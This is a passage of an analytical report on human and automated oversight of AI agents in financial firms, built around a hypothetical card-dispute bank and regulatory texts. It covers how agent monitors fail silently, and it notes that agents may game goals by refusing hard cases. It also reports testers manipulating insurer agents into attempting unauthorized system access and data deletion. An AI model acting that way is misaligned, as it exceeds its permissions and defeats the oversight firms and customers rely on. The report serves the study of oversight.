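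The FSB wants firms to investigate people who approve everything, as well as people whose overrides suggest that the agent is badly out of line with the firm's aims. Neither pattern proves much on its own. An analyst who reverses 40% of alerts may be careless, or may be receiving all the airline disputes in a week when the agent is handling airlines badly. To measure reviewers properly, a bank needs cases where it already knows the right answer.

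Assessment matters even more because the draft also recommends that firms track when people overrule the AI, look for patterns, and use them to improve both the AI and the oversight process. If analysts uphold refusals without reading them, the bank will be refining the agent with thousands of wrong refusals marked as correct.

### The case for flexibility, and the final report

Financial firms generally liked the FSB's approach but did not want it to become rules. In a July submission to the FSB, the Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, argued for proportionate, technology-neutral principles and against making the practices prescriptive (GFMA, 2026). UK Finance, which represents British banks and other financial firms, also supported a proportionate, outcomes-focused approach. It wanted the final report to make clear that specific tools and methods were examples.

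At the card-dispute bank, a rule that a person must approve every decision by an AI agent would require more than 200 analysts. If the bank were under pressure to hire fewer, its analysts would probably end up approving cases they had not read. Applying the same rule to an AI tool that drafts internal emails would waste time.

This flexibility has a weakness, though, because "meaningful" and "proportionate" leave the bank to judge its own arrangements. An operations manager who wants five analysts when the budget allows two can cite the principle, but the finance department would find a minimum review time per alert much harder to ignore. No authority has set such a minimum, and it is hard to see how one number could suit alerts about both a gym fee and a disputed $40,000 payment.

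Voluntary practices can also become binding in practice over time. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, a law firm's note on the June draft, warned that supervisors may come to use the practices as a yardstick even though they are not mandatory. US bankers had a similar experience with SR 11-7.

Reuters reported that the FSB's final report, published on 15 October 2026, strengthened the recommendations on AI agents and called for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses. The new requirement that firms set clear triggers for human approval goes a little further than the June draft, which listed approval "at appropriate checkpoints" as one of several possible limits on agents.

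In June, the FSB suggested adapting human resources controls to AI agents and treating them as "synthetic employees". UK Finance asked the FSB to present this as an illustration, but the FSB removed it. According to Reuters, the FSB's final report instead advises firms to recognise that an agent's reasoning differs from a person's and that it may pursue a goal in unexpected ways.

This was a good change. A manager who tells a new employee to reduce the number of open disputes can assume the employee won't do it by refusing every difficult one, but can't safely assume this of an agent. A reviewer who thinks of the agent as a colleague may not look for that kind of mistake. Some staff controls still work well for agents, such as giving each one its own login and only the access it needs.

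In one example from the final report, testers at a large life insurer manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT. The report also lists the loss of staff skills as a risk. At the card-dispute bank, analysts hired after the agent's launch might never settle a dispute from scratch, so they could pass every training course and still gradually lose the ability that the FSB's test requires.

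### The OCC's component on human controls

The OCC's examiner framework, which creates no duties for banks, treats human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls as one of its sixteen components. Human involvement may vary with the consequences of an action, the AI's autonomy, whether the bank can reverse the action, and the number of actions. For the card-dispute agent, some of these factors support more human involvement and others support less.

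A wrong decision usually has worse consequences on a $5,000 dispute than on a $90 one, so the larger dispute deserves more attention. The agent's autonomy also matters, because the bank needs a monitor more when the agent moves the money itself than it would if the agent only recommended a decision and an analyst made it.

If the bank decides when to review a decision by how reversible it is, it might require approval before large refunds and review refusals afterwards. It can correct a wrongful refusal the next week by paying the customer, but may never recover money it has paid to a fraudster. However, paying the customer later doesn't undo the harm the refusal has already caused her, such as missing her rent because the bank wrongly kept $900.

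It is impractical for people to approve 10,000 decisions a day, so high volume favours human-on-the-loop controls. But high volume also lets one mistake repeat hundreds of times in a single morning, which favours a faster monitor and a stop control that somebody is present to use.

The framework's general principle is that controls could become stronger as the potential consequences of failure or misuse grow. Options include more direct human oversight, tighter limits on autonomy, more independent validation and better arrangements for recovering from failure.

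The OCC also suggests that examiners may classify risk by consequence, how much agency the bank has transferred to the AI, and the degree of human oversight. Including oversight could make the rating circular, because a bank could claim a lower risk rating on the grounds that analysts review the agent's work, then use that rating to justify having fewer analysts. An examiner can avoid this by first rating the agent as if nobody reviewed its work, then assessing what difference the reviewers make.

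US examiners were already asking banks in 2026 about their stop controls and the named individuals responsible for AI. Both are easy to document. The card-dispute bank can produce a diagram of the stop control and the duty manager's name in five minutes, but it would take longer to show that the duty manager knows when to use the control, that someone covers the night shift, and that the control actually stops the agent.

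A named individual matters partly because regulators have become doubtful about relying on a human in the loop. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives from the Bank of England and the FSB had suggested retaining overall accountability is more important. The FSB's June draft is consistent with this view, since it keeps firms and individuals ultimately accountable even if machines do most of the active monitoring.

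Making a senior manager accountable for the agent may improve the conditions for review, because a manager who will have to explain the missed refusals can hire more people or restrict the agent. An analyst with four and a half minutes per alert can do little about the rota, so a bank that holds the analyst responsible for whatever gets through is blaming the person with the least control over the workload. Accountability cannot replace review, however, because the manager will not personally find the unopened email.

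### IOSCO's questions for supervisors

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, published a toolkit on AI in May 2026. It gives supervisors questions to ask firms about governance and human oversight, but does not set binding rules for those firms.

IOSCO's members oversee securities markets, so the toolkit is more relevant to a broker's trading agent than to an agent that handles card disputes. At a bank with a brokerage arm, a bank examiner might ask who can stop the dispute agent, and a securities supervisor might ask the same about the trading agent. The right answers may differ, because a trading agent can do serious damage in seconds. A person who first has to read an alert may be too slow, so automatic limits would have to act first.

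Questions suit a field that changes quickly because a supervisor can ask who is able to intervene, whatever technology the firm uses. But almost any firm will say it has human oversight, so a supervisor learns much more by following up with a request to see the last ten cases in which a person overruled the AI.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and divides the responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is normally the deployer, and a bank that builds its own is usually both provider and deployer.

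Article 14 sets requirements for the system's design. The provider must make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, including through suitable interface tools. The measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
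- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The provider can build human oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Either way, when a bank buys a credit-scoring system, its staff should already have a way to overrule a score.

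Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system in operation. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

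Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires overseers to have competence and authority, which closely match two parts of the FSB's test, but it does not mention incentives. Article 14 comes closest by addressing automation bias, but it concerns only awareness of that bias. A warning on the screen might make an analyst aware of the bias, but it would not change a bonus that depends on closing 60 alerts a day. Article 26 also requires that overseers receive support. It seems reasonable to read this as including enough time, but the article sets no staffing level.

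In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) argues that the human in the loop needs "a real job" and that oversight "should cost a little up front and save us a great deal after". However, the department that pays for oversight often does not receive the savings. The operations department pays for more analysts this year, while the bank later avoids complaints and fines that never appear in a budget.

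The Act lists two financial uses of AI as high-risk. One is assessing people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Banks may also use high-risk systems for non-financial tasks, such as screening job applicants.

Settling card disputes is not on the list, so Articles 14 and 26 would probably not apply if the card-dispute bank used its agent in Dublin. That could change if the bank also had the agent lower the credit limits of customers who often dispute charges, based on the agent's own estimate of whether they would repay. The bank would then be using the agent to assess creditworthiness, and would need to look at the high-risk rules before switching that function on.

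The 2026 amendments delayed these rules. For the uses on the high-risk list, including credit scoring and insurance, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, a bank has about a year to prepare its credit-scoring system. After that, a breach of these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

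### How far the rules reach the monitor

The four texts differ most in their legal force and in whom they address:

| | Addressed to | Legal force | Treatment of oversight tooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSB sound practices | Financial institutions | Voluntary | Recommends alerts, logs and stop controls, and assessment of the overseers |
| OCC framework | Bank examiners | Creates no duties for banks | Includes evidence that controls on AI keep working |
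| IOSCO toolkit | Securities supervisors | Not binding on firms | Questions focus on governance and human oversight of AI |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Binding, from December 2027 for listed uses | Requires interface tools and a way to stop the system |

The FSB, the OCC and the EU all refer to oversight tools in some way, but mostly as something a firm should have. They say much less about how a person should check that the tools work. A bank could read the FSB's list, buy a monitor, install a stop control and train its analysts, and still not notice that 3,000 disputes a day were bypassing the monitor.

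The OCC comes closest to closing this gap. Its framework groups testing, documentation, vendor risk and internal audit under "assurance", which means evidence that controls on AI continue to operate effectively. The dispute monitor is a control on the agent, so an examiner has a good basis for asking when the monitor was last tested. The FSB's draft has a narrower equivalent in its cyber practice, which suggests that simulated attacks can test both an AI system and the controls around it.

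Under the EU AI Act, the argument for reviewing monitoring systems depends on the word "effectively" in Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. If the dashboard for a credit-scoring system dropped a third of the cases without warning, people could not oversee the system effectively, and the provider's design might fall short of Article 14. Article 26 allows a financial institution that deploys a high-risk system to meet its duty to monitor the system's operation by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. A bank would therefore have to consult those rules to find out how thoroughly to check its dashboard.

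## Is reviewing a monitoring system part of supervision?

Reviewing a monitor is part of supervising the AI it watches if the review can show that the monitor has failed and somebody then acts on the result. "Supervision" here means a firm's oversight of its own activity. Reviewing the monitor does not replace looking at what the AI does. No US banking rule establishes this for AI monitors. The best evidence comes from rules for brokers, trading firms and anti-money-laundering controls, which already require firms to check their own automated safeguards, but applying those rules to an AI agent is an inference.

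### Three answers

The argument that reviewing the monitor is part of supervision is that people read very little of the agent's work. At the card-dispute bank, analysts open about 216 of the day's 10,000 disputes, and the monitor's score is the only check on the rest. If the bank has a duty to supervise the agent, it relies on the monitor to meet most of that duty. When the monitor breaks, nobody is supervising the unopened disputes. Keeping the monitor working is therefore as much a part of supervision as reading the alerts. A manager who read every alert but never asked why the queue had shrunk by 30% would have neglected the duty by any ordinary standard.

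The case against calling this review supervision is that someone can confirm that a monitor is running without learning anything about a single dispute. They would not know whether the gym customer got her money back, or whether the agent had started misreading dates. On this view, supervising means examining and judging conduct, and looking after the tools is maintenance, much like servicing speed cameras rather than policing the road. Counting monitor review as supervision would also let a bank report that twelve people supervise its agent when none of them has ever read a case.

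The OCC's examiner framework partly fits this view, because it lists "oversight", which covers who monitors the AI and who is accountable for it, as a separate pillar from "assurance". But the pillars only organise topics for examiners, and they do not imply that assurance is not supervision.

Reviewing a monitoring system counts as supervision if the review can reveal a failure and the failure would lead to a change in what the AI may do. Suppose a test shows that the monitor now catches only 8 of the day's 20 harmful actions, and the bank bars the agent from disputes above $200 until engineers fix the problem. The review has changed the agent's conduct, just as an analyst does by reversing a refusal. If the bank instead files the result where nobody reads it, the review has no effect on the agent.

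It is hard to tell whether a review could reveal a failure. If a reviewer finds no faults for three years, the monitor may be sound or the test may be useless, and the paperwork looks the same either way. Under the conditional answer, the same test can also count as supervision at one bank but not at another, depending on who receives the result. That is odd as a definition of supervision, but it makes sense for a duty to supervise, because a test result makes customers no safer until somebody acts on it.

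### What existing rules require

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms, has separate rules for supervising staff and for checking that supervision. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a firm to have a system for supervising its staff, in which registered principals (managers qualified to supervise) review transactions and record their reviews in writing. *3120. Supervisory Control System* requires designated principals to test whether the firm's supervisory procedures are reasonably designed and to change them where the tests show a need.

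FINRA's *Supervision Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives examples of a supervisory procedure and a control procedure. Under the supervisory procedure, a department head initials every new account form before the first trade. Under the control procedure, compliance staff read FINRA's weekly updates and revise the firm's supervisory procedures when requirements change. A firm with only one kind of procedure would breach the rule that requires the other. Yet FINRA's *Supervision* presents three rules, including these two, as a single scheme "addressing the supervision of firms". Testing the supervisory system is therefore part of supervision in the broad sense, but it can't replace reviewing brokers' work.

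FINRA has also addressed software that searches employees' emails for suspicious words, which is similar to an AI monitor. Firms may use such software, but each supervisor "is responsible for any deficiency in the system's criteria" that makes it unreasonably designed, according to FINRA's notice as quoted in Bond Case Briefs' *SEC OKs FINRA's New Supervisory Rules* (2014). A word list that flags "guaranteed profit" would miss "you can't lose", and a supervisor could not excuse the gap by pointing out that the system had flagged nothing. This is good support for treating review of a monitoring system as part of supervision. Rule 3110 is too, because it excuses firms from reviewing every transaction in detail only if they use a reasonably designed, risk-based review system, and someone has to know whether the design is reasonable before the firm can rely on it.

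Rule 3110 also supports those who say no. FINRA says that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review," and the firm's records must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action on a significant problem. FINRA's statement is about correspondence, so applying it to someone who opens a dashboard, sees a green light and closes it is an inference, though a small one.

Some activities are too fast for a person to supervise one action at a time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers that send orders directly to an exchange, or give customers that access, to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like mistakes. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) describes a faulty algorithm that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20.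 If staff took two minutes to notice, the algorithm could enter 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The broker must regularly review whether these controls are effective and promptly address any issues. A broker that found a control had stopped working and didn't fix it would breach the rule, even if it had kept perfect records of its reviews. The rule is therefore close to the conditional answer. The broker must also review its business activity at least once a year to make sure the controls are effective overall, so it can't assess them in isolation from the trading they are meant to restrain.

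The EU's rules for algorithmic trading distinguish monitoring an algorithm from reviewing the tools used to monitor it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor its trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event. A separate article requires the firm to review its automated surveillance system, which looks for market manipulation, at least once a year. The review covers the system's filters and settings, including how well it limits false alarms and missed cases, so reading alerts would not be enough. Since the duties are in different articles, a firm presumably can't substitute the yearly review for real-time monitoring.

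New York's Part 504 comes closest to the card-dispute monitor. It covers the systems that state-regulated institutions use to detect money laundering and block payments that breach sanctions. The text, as published by the legal information site Justia, requires end-to-end testing before and after a system goes live, covering input data, detection logic, model validation and output, as relevant. Institutions must also identify every source of relevant data and ensure that all of it reaches the monitor. A similar rule for AI agents would have made someone responsible for the 3,000 mobile-app disputes that bypassed the bank's monitor.

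Part 504 also requires funding and qualified staff for this work, as well as a record of any area that needs material improvement and of the repairs planned or under way. The bank in the example may already do all this for its money-laundering monitor, in which case it could extend the same routine to the dispute monitor.

| Rule | Who reviews | What they review | How often | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
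| FINRA Rule 3110 | Registered principals; the firm as a whole for the annual review | Transactions, correspondence and each line of business | Continuing, with a business review at least once a year | Principals record their reviews in writing |
| FINRA Rule 3120 | Designated principals | Whether supervisory procedures are reasonably designed | Report at least once a year | Principals report to senior management; the chief executive certifies the firm's processes under Rule 3130 |
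| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | The broker, with no particular reviewer named | Effectiveness of controls on orders | Regularly, and at least once a year | Chief executive |
| EU 2017/589, validation | Risk function, then internal audit where there is one | Algorithms, governance, continuity plans and legal compliance | Once a year | Senior management approves the report |
| EU 2017/589, surveillance | The firm, with no particular reviewer named | Surveillance system, filters and settings | At least once a year | No separate signature |
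| New York Part 504 | Qualified staff or consultants | The monitoring system, from data sources to output | At intervals based on risk, with continuing analysis of thresholds | Every director, or a senior officer, by 15 April each year |

Annual review would be a weak safeguard for the dispute agent if the bank did nothing else. If the mobile-app fault began the day after a review, the agent could settle more than a million disputes unmonitored before the next review. In about 1,750 of them, it would take a harmful action that a working monitor would have caught.

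The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA)'s *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) addresses this problem for the controls that block bad orders. Under the briefing, firms should test these controls before deployment, after a major change, and after any event suggesting that they may not work as designed. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The briefing is not binding, but a bank could sensibly apply both points to its monitor. Connecting the mobile app to new software would then have triggered a test in the same week.

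### What a signature adds

New York introduced its certification after investigations found failings in monitoring programs, which it attributed to weak governance, oversight and accountability at senior levels (Justia, *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*). An institution can comply through either a resolution signed by every director or a finding by a senior officer (WilmerHale, *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring*, 2016). It must keep the supporting records for five years (Justia, *Annual Board Resolution or Senior Officer(s) Compliance Finding*).

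According to Crisil, an analytics firm, the signers declare that they have reviewed the necessary documents, taken all necessary steps to confirm compliance, and believe to the best of their knowledge that the program complies. A director who signs this has a good reason to ask how the bank knows that every transaction reaches the monitor. But the director hasn't tested anything, and would probably also sign after reading a confident report from a careless reviewer.

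Rule 15c3-5 has required an annual certification by the chief executive for more than a decade. The SEC treats it as separate from the certification under FINRA Rule 3130, so the same chief executive may sign both. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* still lists firms that had not set reasonable order limits or credit thresholds before trading. A firm can therefore have a duty to certify and still lack some controls altogether. These findings are poor evidence that the certification is useless, though, because they do not show how many more firms would have failed without it.

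### Monitoring, validation and audit under SR 26-2

SR 26-2 probably covers the bank's classifier but not its agent. It divides the work of checking a model among ongoing monitoring, validation and internal audit. For the classifier, ongoing monitoring might mean comparing its scores each month with which actions later proved harmful. Validation would combine those results with tests of the classifier's design and data. Internal audit would then check how well the bank does this work, generally without repeating the tests.

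Monitor review therefore belongs mostly to ongoing monitoring and validation, with audit checking that work. This is an inference, because the Federal Reserve's guidance covers models in general and does not discuss monitors of AI agents. Alert review fits none of the three functions, because an analyst who opens the gym case is using the classifier's output, much as a loan officer uses a credit score. The analyst's decisions can still inform validation, since the guidance describes feedback from such users as valuable.

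The guidance sets no yearly deadline and requires no signature. Under it, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than the reviewer's place in the organisation, whereas the EU regulation assigns its validation report to the risk management function. A US bank could have a capable data scientist from another department validate the monitor, as long as that person could provide effective challenge.

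Effective challenge requires the standing to get a model changed, so a reviewer whose findings never change anything does not meet the standard. SR 26-2 is therefore closer to saying that review counts as supervision if it leads to changes than to a plain yes. However, the changes it refers to are changes to the model, which here is the monitor.

The difference matters when a monitor fails. The guidance suggests tighter limits on a model that a bank uses before validating it. For a doubtful credit model, this makes sense because the bank makes fewer decisions with it. But limiting the use of a doubtful monitor could make things worse, since the agent would keep settling 10,000 disputes a day with less supervision. The bank should limit the agent instead, which SR 26-2 leaves to the bank's own risk policies.

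### Three people who say they review the monitor

Suppose three employees at the card-dispute bank all list "reviewing the AI monitoring system" among their duties.

An analyst who reads the alerts examines the agent's real decisions and can reverse them. She is therefore supervising the agent's work under any of the three answers, but she isn't reviewing the monitor.

A technician checks every morning that the monitor's dashboard is green. The check takes a minute and would reveal a crash. But the green light shows only that the software is running, so it stays on while the mobile-app disputes bypass the monitor. For that fault, his check cannot meet even the first half of the conditional answer. He may also lack the standing to act on a problem. ESMA gives a trading firm's IT function as an example of a group that should not count as having the powers, tools and procedures to challenge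 a trader independently.

A tester sends the monitor 50 disputes that she knows the agent handled harmfully. The monitor should flag about 40 but flags only 22. She can halt the agent, or restrict it to small disputes while engineers look for the cause. Her work meets both conditions for counting as supervision, although she learns nothing from it about today's gym customers.

None of the securities or money-laundering rules applies to card disputes. If similar duties did apply, the three employees would meet them roughly as follows:

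| Duty, by analogy | Analyst | Technician | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the activity itself (Rule 3110) | Yes, for flagged disputes | No | No, unless she also reads current cases |
| Test the supervisory procedures (Rule 3120) | No | No | In part, because she tests the monitor but not how analysts handle alerts |
| Review controls and fix problems promptly (Rule 15c3-5) | No | Only for a crash | Yes, if the repair follows |
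| Review the surveillance system and its settings (EU 2017/589) | No | No | Yes, if she also checks false alarms and coverage |
| Test from end to end (Part 504) | No | No | Only if her cases start where real disputes enter |
| Validate the monitor (SR 26-2) | No, but her decisions are useful data | No | In part, if she is independent of its builders |

The tester could still miss the mobile-app fault. If she feeds her 50 cases directly into the classifier, they skip the broken connection, and the monitor may score all of them correctly. Part 504's requirement to test from end to end is useful because it covers that connection. Her independence also matters. Under Rule 3110, supervisors generally may not supervise their own activities or have their pay set by the people they supervise. The same principle would keep her from certifying a monitor she had built or reporting to the manager whose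 bonus depends on the agent.

Her power to halt the agent goes beyond what most of these rules require for people who check controls. Under Rule 3120, the principals who test supervision must be able to change the supervisory procedures, which is different from stopping trading. The EU regulation comes closer, but it gives the duty to start remedial action, including an orderly withdrawal from the market if necessary, to the staff who monitor trading in real time, not to whoever conducts the yearly surveillance review.

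So the second half of the conditional answer, that a failed monitor should lead to a change in what the AI may do, is mostly inference. The argument for it is that repairs take time. If engineers need six days to fix the monitor, the agent settles another 60,000 disputes in the meantime. The tester doesn't need to hold the stop control herself, as long as her result reliably reaches someone who does. A complete halt would leave the bank needing more than 200 analysts by the next morning, so she might hesitate to order one after a single bad test. She could take a smaller step, such as requiring approval for all refusals above $200, much sooner.

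### Does every reviewer need a reviewer?

One objection is that if a monitor needs a reviewer because it can fail unnoticed, the reviewer seems to need one too. She may choose easy cases, copy last month's results or misunderstand what she is testing. Whoever checks her should be checked as well, so the bank must either keep adding reviewers forever or stop at a person whom nobody checks. If it can stop there, on this argument, it could have stopped at the monitor and saved the money spent on review.

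Under existing rules, the chain of review ends with a firm's leaders. In the EU regulation, it runs from the risk function to internal audit and then to senior management. It ends with the chief executive for US brokers, and with the board or a senior officer in New York. But a director who signs a compliance finding relies on the people below, so the final signature establishes who is to blame but adds little new evidence.

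Part of the objection is wrong, because each extra check can reduce the risk even if none is perfect. Suppose the monitor develops a silent fault in 5% of months and the tester misses one fault in five. The bank then has an undiscovered fault in 1% of months. If a colleague runs different tests and independently misses one fault in five, the figure falls to 0.2%. But if the colleague only reads the tester's report and spots 5% of the faults the tester missed, it falls only to 0.95%. Adding reviewers is worthwhile when they look at different evidence, but a long chain of people reading one another's reports is expensive and finds few additional faults.

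A better reply is that the chain can end in evidence that does not come from the monitor. The EU regulation already requires something like this. Trading firms must reconcile their own logs with records from exchanges, brokers and other outside parties, and the European Commission requires them to do so in real time where those parties provide the information in real time. The card-dispute bank could compare its monitor's daily total with the card network's list of disputes, which would reveal 3,000 missing disputes whatever a reviewer thought of the monitor.

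Reconciled accounts have an obvious limit, though. If all 10,000 disputes reach the monitor and it scores them badly, the totals match perfectly.

Customer complaints can reveal some of the bad scores. Suppose 60% of the harmful actions that get through are wrongful refusals, and a quarter of those customers complain. When the monitor is working, it misses four harmful actions a day, which leads to about 18 complaints a month. When 3,000 disputes bypass it, complaints rise to about 40. A complaints manager would probably notice that, even with no knowledge of classifiers. But if the monitor missed five harmful actions a day instead of four, complaints would rise only to about 22, which could easily be chance.

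Realised losses help the bank detect wrongful payouts, which complaints rarely reveal. The bank may eventually see fraud losses rise, though that could take months. A wrongful refusal saves the bank $90, so a bank that judged its agent by losses alone might approve of behaviour it should stop. The bank needs to track both complaints and losses, and even together they miss customers who are wrongly refused and give up without complaining.

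Outside evidence can also lose its independence by accident. If the bank uses the same AI agent to sort complaints, the agent might read the gym customer's letter, find that it has already decided her case, and mark the complaint as resolved. The manager would then see 18 or fewer complaints a month, no matter how the monitor performed. People who don't rely on the agent's decisions should count at least a sample of the original letters.

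FINRA's rules make complaints a formal part of this process. Firms must have procedures to capture, acknowledge and respond to every written complaint. At firms with at least $200 million in annual revenue, the FINRA report on tests of supervision must also tabulate the complaints they reported to the regulator, where applicable. Senior managers therefore see the test results beside evidence from outside the supervisory system. This suggests that the chain of reviewers can reasonably stop there. Someone still has to read the table, but a director can compare complaint counts without knowing how to validate a classifier, and the customers who complained had no reason to make the monitor look good.

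## Do human reviewers catch errors, and how can a firm tell?

Human reviewers catch many of the errors that reach them but miss a substantial share, and they miss more when errors are rare or when an automated system has already marked a case as fine. A firm doesn't know which everyday review decisions were wrong, so it has to measure its reviewers' catch rate by testing them on cases with known answers.

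Most of the evidence comes from outside finance. *PixSim* (2026) describes a simulator of fraud in instant payments. Its developers assumed that analysts spend a median of six minutes on each alert, noting that there was "no public source" for the figure. They also had to assume that analysts would stop 85% of flagged payments made by a thief who had taken over an account, and 55% of those a scammer had talked the customer into making. A bank that wants measured figures will mostly have to collect its own.

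### The arithmetic of a day's alerts

The card-dispute bank's analysts spend about 36 hours a day reading 216 alerts, of which 16 concern a harmful action. Suppose they recognise 70% of the harmful actions they read. The bank then stops:

20 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 11 harmful actions a day

The other nine get through. The monitor never flags four of them, so better training for analysts can't help with those. Analysts read the remaining five and approve them, which a better monitor can't prevent.

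Lowering the threshold so that the monitor catches 18 harmful actions but produces about 517 alerts could reduce the number of harmful actions the bank stops. If analysts still recognised 70% of the harmful actions the monitor caught, the bank would stop about 13. But the same staff would have about four minutes per alert instead of ten, and only 3.5% of the alerts would be real. If they recognised fewer than 62%, the bank would stop fewer harmful actions than it did at the old threshold.

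Human review can cause real threats to be missed, even when staff have plenty of time, because reviewers can mistake them for false alarms. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models this effect for cyberattack alerts. With minimal review, the modelled defence detected 97.1% of attacks and had a false-alarm rate of 12.6%. When analysts reviewed every alert, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.7%, but detection also fell, to 88.5%, because of the model's assumption that analysts recognise only 90% of real attacks.

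The card-dispute bank is making a similar trade-off. It could undo all 216 flagged decisions without reading them, which would fix the 16 harmful ones but also reverse about 200 sound ones. Analysts who read them instead keep most of the sound decisions but miss five harmful ones. This trade-off is probably worthwhile, but the bank should make it knowingly.

### Why people miss rare errors

About 93% of the bank's alerts are false alarms, and the share is higher for many real monitoring teams. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates that put it above 95% for alerts about money laundering and suspicious trading. Analysts in these jobs spend nearly all day looking at cases with nothing wrong.

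People miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues first measured it by having people search for a target in images, such as X-rays of bags. When they cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

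Experience doesn't seem to protect people from missing rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no significant difference between novices and professionals (radiologists and airport screeners). When targets were rare, people could tell them from other items about as well, but wanted more evidence before reporting one. The average shift in how much evidence they wanted was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but may be an overestimate. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results.

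A dispute analyst sorts cases rather than searching pictures, and in some sorting tasks the opposite happens. As one category becomes rarer, people widen it to include borderline cases. Caruso and colleagues link the difference to feedback. People who learn the right answer after every case keep hearing that nothing was wrong, so they grow reluctant to report a problem. People who get no feedback may start to doubt their standards and report too much. An analyst who rarely learns how a dispute turned out could therefore drift either way, approving the gym refusal or reversing sound refusals.

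The effect of a long shift is less clear. Older research on vigilance also suggested that people miss rare signals, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments were brief. Medical images and dispute files stay in view until the reader moves on.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* suggests that people miss rare targets because their minds wander more when targets are rare. The same could happen when analysts review files. If so, an analyst might spot the gym customer's email at 9 a.m. and miss an identical one at 4 p.m., and shorter sessions might help more than further training. How quickly attention fades among people who read financial alerts is still a guess.

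### When a machine has already given an answer

Analysts at the card-dispute bank see the agent's decision beside each alert, so automation bias can lead them to miss more errors. The bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

The experiment closest to alert review tested an AI agent that Microsoft developed to sort suspicious emails. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 professional security analysts each judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Of these analysts, 52 worked without the agent, while 56 saw its verdict, a short explanation and its approximate accuracy. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono, who works for Microsoft, planted two in each queue of 25 by labeling one malicious email harmless and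 one harmless email malicious.

Analysts who saw the false all-clear missed the malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who worked without the agent. False accusations made little difference, as analysts judged the harmless email malicious 54% of the time with the agent and 48% without it, a gap that could easily be chance. But each analyst saw only one such email, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

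The analysts had reason to trust the agent's all-clears, since Bono had told them that these were right about 95% of the time. Although a malicious email was worth four points and a harmless email one point, an analyst with no other information would still have scored best by accepting every all-clear. But the analysts did have other information, in the files attached to each email.

The same trial is also good evidence that review can help. In normal use, Microsoft's agent closes the emails it classifies as harmless, and people read only the rest. Bono calculated that analysts working this way would find 3.1 to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, depending on the agent's accuracy and how common malicious emails were. Only 42% of the emails that unaided analysts called malicious were malicious. This rose to 88% when analysts had an agent that was correct for 80% of the emails it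 flagged as malicious, and the share of malicious emails that analysts caught did not change significantly.

Bono concludes that people have little reason to reread what the agent has cleared, because they tend to agree with it. At the card-dispute bank, this supports having an alert queue, but if staff read only the alerts, nobody would look for the four harmful actions a day that the monitor misses. The bank could ask staff to read a sample of unflagged disputes without telling them that the monitor had given those disputes low scores.

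Some errors are also much harder to spot than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 online workers and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and made some wrong. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the reporting rules.

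Refunding $900 instead of $90 is like a mistyped number, while misapplying a deadline in the card network's rules is more like breaking a reporting rule. A firm's catch rate could therefore be 70% overall but near 30% for disputes that require specialist knowledge. The experiment provides little evidence about rare errors, because four of the seven tables that counted towards the results contained an error.

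### Green's critique of human oversight

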